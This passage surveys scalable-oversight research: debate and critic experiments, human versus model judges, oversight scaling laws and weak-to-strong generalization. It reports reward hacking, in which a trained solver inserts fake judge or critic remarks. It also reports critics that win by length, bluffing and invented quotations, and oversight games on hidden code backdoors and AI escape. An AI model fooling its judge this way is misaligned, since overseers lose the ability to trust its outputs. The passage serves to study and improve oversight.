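By 2026, researchers were finding larger gains on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model, the proposer, write a solution and argue for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then stated whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancy, with the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

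Nobody had to defend a position they thought was false, so the proposer was often right, and a judge that approved everything could have had high accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages two separate scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

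| Strong model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic (macro-F1 points) | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
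| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The judge benefited from a critic in three of the five pairs. The gap in how many problems the two models solve alone doesn't explain which pairs gained, since it was just under nine points for both the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, yet only the Qwen judge benefited. The two pairs that gained nothing differed from the others in two ways. Their critics were no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so they had nothing useful to add. Their judges also worked through the problem themselves less often when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts.

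Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which of them matters more. It also covered only five pairs, and the gain for the first Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. But researchers can easily check both conditions before running a large experiment. They can have the critic and the judge separately classify a sample of solutions, and then read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

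In the pairs that improved, the critic mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions stayed roughly the same. A critic might point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then trace that input through the code.

Judges that saw the critic's verdict scored within three points of the critic. They could have done this by trusting the critic blindly, which is a new form of Bowman's difficulty. The transcripts are evidence against this explanation, because in the three successful pairs the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts. A stronger test would be to have some critics lie and see whether the judges still follow them.

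Later rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. A single critique therefore gives nearly all the benefit with less work, at least when the models are not trained on the judge's verdicts.

Debate can also make a capable judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a true and a false statement about an obscure scientific or technical development, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both judges could already answer most of the questions, so debate had much more room to lower their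 accuracy than to raise it. Questions that stronger models answer and weaker models fail would have tested debate under conditions closer to its intended use.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven model judges, and no panel format raised accuracy significantly. When all the judges were copies of the same model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority switched to the correct one. This pattern reversed when the panel included different models.

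### Having the strong models settle their disagreement

Researchers can ask two strong models to work out together who is right, instead of having them compete for the judge's vote. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had each model look for the crux of the disagreement, the premise or step on which their arguments differed. After each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when the two agreed or after five turns.

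The test used 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a similar benchmark called SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, two strong models had independently given different answers, exactly one of which was right. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| How the judge or strong model answered | Average accuracy |
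|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate advice from both strong models | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better strong model of each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and benchmarks. In a further comparison using judges of different strengths, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels of judge. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can learn from the conflict between them.

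Without help, the judge had to choose from all the options, but after a debate it only had to choose between two answers, one of which was right. Guessing at random between the two would score 50%, so the rise from 19.6% to 49.2% is not evidence that the judges learned anything from the debates. A judge that always followed the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, which is higher than the judges scored with any of the methods.

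The two strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all of the judge's mistakes therefore came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, where the model that started with the right answer gives it up. The experiment mostly measures whether two honest models can correct each other, which is useful to know but is a different question from whether a weak judge can oversee them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth. To test the method without that assumption, researchers could secretly instruct one of the two models to defend its wrong answer.

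### Training against the judge

In all these experiments, the arguing models stay fixed. If developers instead train the strong model with a judge's verdicts as rewards, it can gradually learn what fools the judge, which is a form of reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic can prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the rewards.

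The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. It voted eight times on whether each solution had the right final answer, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly, which showed roughly how good the model could get.

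Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The longer reliability matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

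| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. This measure resembles the PGR used for weak-to-strong generalization, but its lower reference point is a strong model trained without the critic, rather than a weak teacher.

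Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Adding a critic helped this judge, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal. This fits the result of Elasky and colleagues, whose successful judges checked solutions for themselves and gained nothing from rebuttals. A judge that can't work through a problem itself benefits more from further argument, so researchers need to include such judges when they test whether extra rounds help.

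The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations from the solution.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The solver could get more reward by solving the problem than by obeying, so prompting it to lie is a mild test of oversight during training. A model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct. The judge and the solver also came from the same model family and worked on problems with clear answers, while a person overseeing a far more capable AI might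 fail in different ways.

### Measuring success at several gap sizes

An experiment with one judge and one strong model tests oversight at only one capability gap, so it doesn't show what will happen as the gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) therefore treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and had many models play both roles. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The same Elo formula as before converts the difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's into the overseer's chance of success.

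They then compared each model's rating in each game with its general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They propose that skill in a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all, so its rating stays flat as general ability increases. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line. Eventually the rating levels off because more ability stops helping, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses.

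The slope of the rising part differed by game and role. In debate, judges improved with general ability, but more capable debaters were hardly better at defeating the judge, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, attackers improved faster than overseers.

The size of the gap alone therefore can't predict the result. Suppose, as in debate, that a judge's rating in the game rises by one point for each point of general ability, while a debater's rating stays flat as its general ability rises. A judge that starts 200 points ahead in the game succeeds 76% of the time. Widening the gap in general ability by 200 points with stronger debaters leaves that rate at 76%, but widening it by the same amount with a weaker judge lowers the rate to 50%. Researchers should vary each side separately and report both models' general ability along with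 the gap.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 points above the overseer in general ability. They allowed a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes inspection helps to oversee a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so they chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
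|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden killer in a group) | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame (stopping an AI from escaping) | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the other games only because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate's estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above chance. An overseer that acts at random almost never wins the other games, so researchers should report how far a method beats chance instead of comparing raw percentages.

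The estimates also go beyond the data. The models that Engels and colleagues used had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. The debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in a reply, and the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that the gap in checking ability would predict debate outcomes better than the gap in general ability.

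The three stages help make sense of findings that seem to conflict. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 study, gained nothing from debate, yet in the training study the weakened judge benefited most from an extra round. Gemma 7B may have been on the lower flat part, too weak to use any argument, while the weakened Gemini judge could still follow one. If so, help from a strong model would be most valuable to judges that can follow some of an argument but still need help. A researcher who tested only two very weak judges would see no improvement in either and might wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

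Finding such a pattern takes at least three or four judges of different strength, who should all judge the same debaters on the same questions. If researchers picked new separating items for each judge, the stronger judges would get harder questions, and researchers couldn't tell whether a change in success came from the gap between judge and debaters or from the questions. A simple solution is to use only items that the strongest judge reliably fails, since the weaker judges will fail most of them too. If the debaters also vary, the weakest debater must be able to solve every item. These conditions leave fewer questions, so researchers need to start with a larger pool.

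## Whether a weak model can stand in for a human overseer

Almost all the judges in debate experiments so far have been language models, but developers also need to know what would help human judges. A weak model differs from a person in what it knows and in how its answer changes when it is shown an argument. It also has no aims of its own for the strong system to learn.

### People with an unreliable assistant

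Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment with people in 2022, using two sets of four-option questions. MMLU is mostly practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Their assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that was given the whole story but often made mistakes. Participants could question it however they liked, and could reset the conversation to check whether it gave the same answer again.

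| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person and model together | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat its best solo result by about ten points on both tasks. The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers left out the best participant in each group because these two, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, already outperformed the model. There would have been no gap to test if they had stayed in, but leaving them out also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

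Participants sometimes accepted confident false claims. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues did not think chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems.

### What the person adds

People could have gained this much without overseeing the model. If they know the answers to 43% of the MMLU questions and guess the rest, they would score the 57% they achieved alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those questions too, they would score 76%, almost exactly the observed result. The same calculation gives 72% on QuALITY, about five points below the observed result. It probably overestimates what this strategy would score, since the model is likely to do worse on questions that people find hard.

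*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this explanation in the original data. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but this is no evidence that long cross-examination was what helped.

They then tested 192 people on subjects that few of them knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each person answered four two-option questions, and the model's first answer was right on three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its first answer. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. Kenton and colleagues had found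 much the same with model judges.

In a second study, 106 people saw a model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten people who did the research without seeing any model's answer scored 73%, about the same as those who saw one.

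A weak model usually has little knowledge that a stronger one lacks, so it doesn't have the advantage that probably helped Bowman's participants. In this respect, it may represent future overseers better than people today do, because future systems will have most of their overseers' knowledge.

People and weak models fail different questions. Some models failed the questions in Humanity's First Exam, which are easy for people, while GPQA is hard for people outside the relevant field. A person may therefore do as well as the strong model on questions that the weak model fails, so researchers should test people on the questions without a model's help before a human trial.

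### How people and models change their minds

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested 507 people. These people and all eight judge models faced the same debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about ten little-known developments.

Each person first chose between two opposing general claims, for example that engineers have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers called people who chose the true claim "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Each person then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into such flights and gave up. In the basic debate experiment, people then read three rounds of argument about the specific statements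 and chose between them again.

The five commercial judge models were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. To create erroneous judges, the researchers wrote a false general belief into a model's standing instructions and told it to respond from that perspective. They created grounded judges the same way, but with a true belief. The table shows the share of each group that changed its specific answer after a debate.

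| Judge | Grounded: wrong to right | Grounded: right to wrong | Erroneous: wrong to right | Erroneous: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 0% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 2.0% | 21.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0% | 0% | 20.2% | 3.5% |

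Debate raised the accuracy of people who started with a false general belief from 20% to 44%. When the judges were models with a false belief in their instructions, debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like the human judges, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%.

The human figures in the table come from only 92 people, whose overall accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, and in a group this small even the final score could be luck. But two other groups also read debates and gave their answers before discussing them with anyone. Of the 324 people in all three groups, 58 switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

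People and models also differed in how their confidence changed. After hearing a single consultant, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions gave it no belief, also became less accurate after consultancy, but its confidence fell from 85 to 81. A researcher who used the model in place of people would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether a persuasive adviser makes people overconfident.

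Carro and colleagues caution that the capability gap between the debater and the commercial judge models was narrow, which may partly explain those models' mixed results. The gap was presumably much wider for people, so comparing human and model judges changes both the kind of judge and the size of the gap. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the study's three small open-weight judges, which were much weaker than the debater and may have been too weak to follow the arguments. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

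The false beliefs are another problem, because the researchers measured what people already believed but told the models what to believe. They also told the models to set aside their general knowledge and to change their answer only if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their assigned beliefs 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people and their own beliefs.

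Model judges did better in an earlier comparison. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims about the disease from 63.2% to 70.1%. Model judges scored 69.8% by default and 78.5% when their prompts gave them human-like backgrounds and beliefs. The debaters had reference sources to cite, which fits Carro and colleagues' suggestion that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

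Human judges, like model judges, have mostly done better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which judges, some human and some models, did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception and did about equally badly with both methods.

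### Conveying what the overseer wants

When Bowman proposed using weak models as overseers, a commenter objected that debates over multiple-choice questions leave out the hard part of sandwiching, which is eliciting what a person wants and conveying it to the AI, even when the AI is more capable than the person. For example, a model that writes better than its user may still write a bad wedding speech because it doesn't know which stories would embarrass the couple. No answer key lists what the user wants, and a debate over two fixed options doesn't require the model to find out.

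The commenter still saw a use for weak models. Researchers could give a small model a goal in a hidden prompt, let it interact with a large model, and check whether the large model ends up fulfilling that goal. Bowman's priority remained experiments with people. He replied that he was most interested in using models to explore and pilot techniques quickly before adapting them to people.

A small model with a hidden goal is much like the simulated users that developers already use to test AI agents, and these can be misleading. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with real users in the United States. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 31% of the time with real ones. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39% of the time with real users. Simulation can therefore understate or overstate success, so researchers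 can't correct its results by a fixed amount. The small model's hidden prompt also gives it the full goal from the start, whereas people often discover what they want only when they see a draft.

Simulated users can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Real people tend to disclose more personal information when they have explicit control over it, but some simulated users in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) disclosed less. The study recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses but not to estimate the size of an effect.

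### Which findings need a human trial

Fast experiments with models screen methods well only if the methods that fail with models would also fail with people. Debate is a counterexample. It helped human judges, but a team that screened it with Claude Sonnet 4 alone would have dropped it. Using several judge models makes this mistake less likely, but the judges in the table disagreed so much that a poor average would still be a weak reason to reject a method.

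A reasonable rule is to test a finding with people if it depends on how the judge reacts. Experiments with models are enough to show whether a critic identifies wrong solutions better than the unaided judge, or whether a model in training has started to insert fake remarks from its judge, because these are facts about the strong model's output. Researchers should repeat an experiment with people before drawing conclusions about whether arguments correct false beliefs, how confident overseers become, how large an improvement is, or whether a system has learned what its user wants. They should also run a small human trial when a method fails with model judges even though the strong model's arguments were sound.

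Such a trial needs more people than most of these studies had. If about 18% of judges switch from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong, as in the three groups combined, a researcher needs about 190 people, each judging one debate, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The trial should also compare the method with accepting the strong model's own answer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people scored 55% alone and 71% with help, but the model scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

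## Testing whether a strong model can outgrow a weak teacher

A weak judge evaluates answers that a strong model has already produced. In weak-to-strong generalization, the weak model is instead a teacher that supplies the labels the strong model learns from.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues first trained a small language model, the weak teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of a much larger model, the student, on those labels and another copy, the strong ceiling, on correct labels. They gave all three models the same test and used the scores to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

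The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. They answered 22 sets of two-choice language questions, solved chess puzzles, and predicted which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What helped |
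|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through a chain of intermediate models |
| Preferred replies | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the conversations |

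The confidence reward reinforces the student's high-confidence answers when the teacher's labels contradict them. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the reward raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

In many cases, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the true labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

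EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. None of the group's attempts to increase the gain worked consistently. The confidence reward did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079 on one test and 0.135 on another). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it when the gap between teacher and student was small.

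Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than today's models copy those of small models. The students had also probably read human answers to similar questions during their original training. To test whether this explained the gains, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, label pictures for DINO, a system that had learned from images without any labels. They still found a PGR of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so a student can outperform its teacher on a task whose answers it has never seen.

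### Why separating items belong in the test set

Questions that the strong model answers correctly and the weak model fails are a poor training set for the student. The weak model's labels for these questions are all wrong, so a student that learned these labels perfectly would reproduce the weak model's errors.

Removing these items from the training set would also spoil the experiment. Researchers need the answer key to identify them, so removing them would give the student information that a real overseer would not have. The training set should be an ordinary sample that includes both the teacher's right and wrong labels. Researchers can still sort the test items by which models answer them correctly, because the student does not learn from the test items.

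The test set should not consist only of separating items either. On questions with two options, anyone with access to the teacher could score 100% by reversing its answers. Such a test would also fail to detect any loss of accuracy on questions the teacher gets right.

### Two students with the same PGR

Suppose a test has 100 items. The teacher gets 60 right and the ceiling gets 80 right. Two students each get 72 right, so both have a PGR of (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

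| Who answers correctly | Items | Student A right | Student B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teacher and ceiling | 55 | 53 | 55 |
| Only the ceiling (separating items) | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| Only the teacher | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 72 |

The score on separating items is 60% for student A and 48% for student B. Student A learned more that its teacher could not have taught it directly, but it also lost four answers that the teacher had right. Student B lost none. The numerator of the PGR adds up these gains and losses:

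student − weak = (right where the teacher is wrong) − (wrong where the teacher is right).

This is 16 − 4 for student A and 12 − 0 for student B, so both improve on the teacher by 12 items.

This difference affects how many of a student's mistakes an overseer can catch by comparing its answers with the teacher's. If each question has two options, student B gives the same answer as its teacher on all 28 questions it gets wrong. An overseer who looked into every disagreement would find 12 cases, all of them mistakes by the teacher, and would catch none of student B's mistakes. The same check on student A would turn up 20 disagreements but catch only four of its 28 mistakes.

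The score on separating items is also hard to interpret without the other rows. A student that guessed on every two-option question would get about half of the separating items right, slightly more than student B. But it would get only about half of the "both right" items, and its overall score of 50 would be below the teacher's.

Twenty-five items are too few to show that student A is really better on them. Researchers would need about 270 separating items for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 48%, if the two students' results are independent. Separating items make up a quarter of the test, so the whole test would need more than 1,000 items.

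Even a perfect training method would probably not score 100%. Some items count as "only the ceiling right" because one copy of the model happened to get them right, and another copy might not, as with Zhong and colleagues' BERT models. Researchers can train a second ceiling with a new seed and score it on the separating items chosen with the first. If it gets 22 of the 25 right, 22 is a fairer target for the student than 25.

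### What the student could do before training

PGR measures progress from the teacher's score, but the student does not start there. It may already be much better than its teacher, or worse. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, therefore used a different measure, which they call recovery:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student).

Their method is meant to identify the teacher's wrong labels. A small network takes the teacher's internal state as input and estimates the chance that a label is right. They train this network on a different dataset with correct labels. The student then trains only on the teacher's labels with the highest estimates. In one experiment on world knowledge, a teacher with 1 billion parameters, which scored 43.1%, provided the labels for a student with 13 billion. Both measures can be calculated from their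 results.

| Student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12% |
| Trained on the most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Trained on correct labels (ceiling) | 81.2% | 1.00 | 100% |

The weak labels improved the student by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of its PGR of 0.83 came from what it could do before it had seen any labels. Researchers who report PGR should therefore also test the untrained student, ideally on each of the four types of item. If the untrained student already answers 14 of the 25 separating items in the example correctly, student A's score of 15 is a gain of only one item.

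The table also suggests how much wrong labels can harm training. Another small teacher scored 52.6% on the same kind of question, and filtering its labels raised the share of correct ones in the training set to 98%. The filter transferred well to new datasets of the same format but did worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also tends to select easier items. Some other methods train only on easy items or use no labels at all.

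A weak model can also help by criticising the strong model's answers, without labelling anything. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, but in training they kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so they needed the answer key.

### Teachers that make different mistakes

A teacher that is less accurate overall may still know things that its student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether students gain more from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own. They measured similarity with chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

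CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the results over all the options. They then average over the questions. The term c_exp is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If every question has n options, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right one,

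c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(n − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. In the 100-item example, suppose each question has two options and the models are always certain of their answers. The teacher and the ceiling agree on the 70% of items that they both get right or both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so the CAPA is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. Correcting for chance matters because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree on at least 81% of questions. With more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which an older measure called error consistency does not.

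Goel and colleagues paired four weak teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The less similar the teacher and the untrained student were, the more the student's accuracy improved (r = −0.85).

Much of that correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind its teacher has more to gain and also tends to agree with it less. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but meant that similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. They also caution that they haven't shown cause and effect, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

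The average accuracies show how much a teacher's separate knowledge could add.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Strong student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling, trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling and teacher, if their knowledge were combined | 89.2% |

The weak teacher had trained on correct labels for each task, so it initially outperformed its larger student. The averages give a PGR of 3.3 / 7.1, or 0.46. The student closed only a third of the gap to the combined ceiling. In the 100-item example, a student that knew everything either model knew would get 85 items right and have a PGR of 1.25, so the "ceiling" in the formula isn't a true upper limit.

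If the combined figure counts every item that at least one of the two models got right, about 10% of the test items were separating items, and only the teacher got another 2.9% right. At that rate, a test would need about 2,700 items to include 270 separating ones.

Goel and colleagues also broke down the trained student's accuracy by type of item. The student got 71.9% of the separating items right, which they attribute to elicitation of what it already knows, because the teacher answered these items wrong. On items that only the teacher got right, the student scored 42.2%, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher.

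The evidence for elicitation is stronger than the evidence for transferred knowledge. These tasks have two options, so a student that guessed would get about half of the items in either group right, and a second copy of the ceiling might also get some of the items that only the teacher got right by luck. If the student did much better on those items than on the items that both the teacher and the ceiling got wrong, the teacher's labels would be the likely reason.

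Differences between models may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the correction for chance. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Models from different developers rarely gave the same wrong answer to Li's questions about rare facts, but those questions weren't multiple-choice, a format in which one plausible wrong option can lead many models to the same mistake.

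When the teacher and student make the same mistake, the question falls in the "neither right" row of the table, and the teacher can't correct the student. Shared mistakes also affect models that judge answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Researchers who use two models from one family in an oversight experiment should therefore report how similar they are.

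### Agents that search for better training methods

In the study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents looked for ways to raise the PGR, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, each training run took less than two hours, and the teacher did better than chance. A teacher at chance level would have given the student nothing to learn from. The models differ in both size and generation, so the gap between them probably reflects differences in both knowledge and reasoning.

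Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student internally grouped similar examples.

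Because the agents saw a score after every submission, they were partly fitting their methods to the test, so results on other tasks are better evidence of how well the methods work. The researchers applied two of the methods, changing at most their settings, to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

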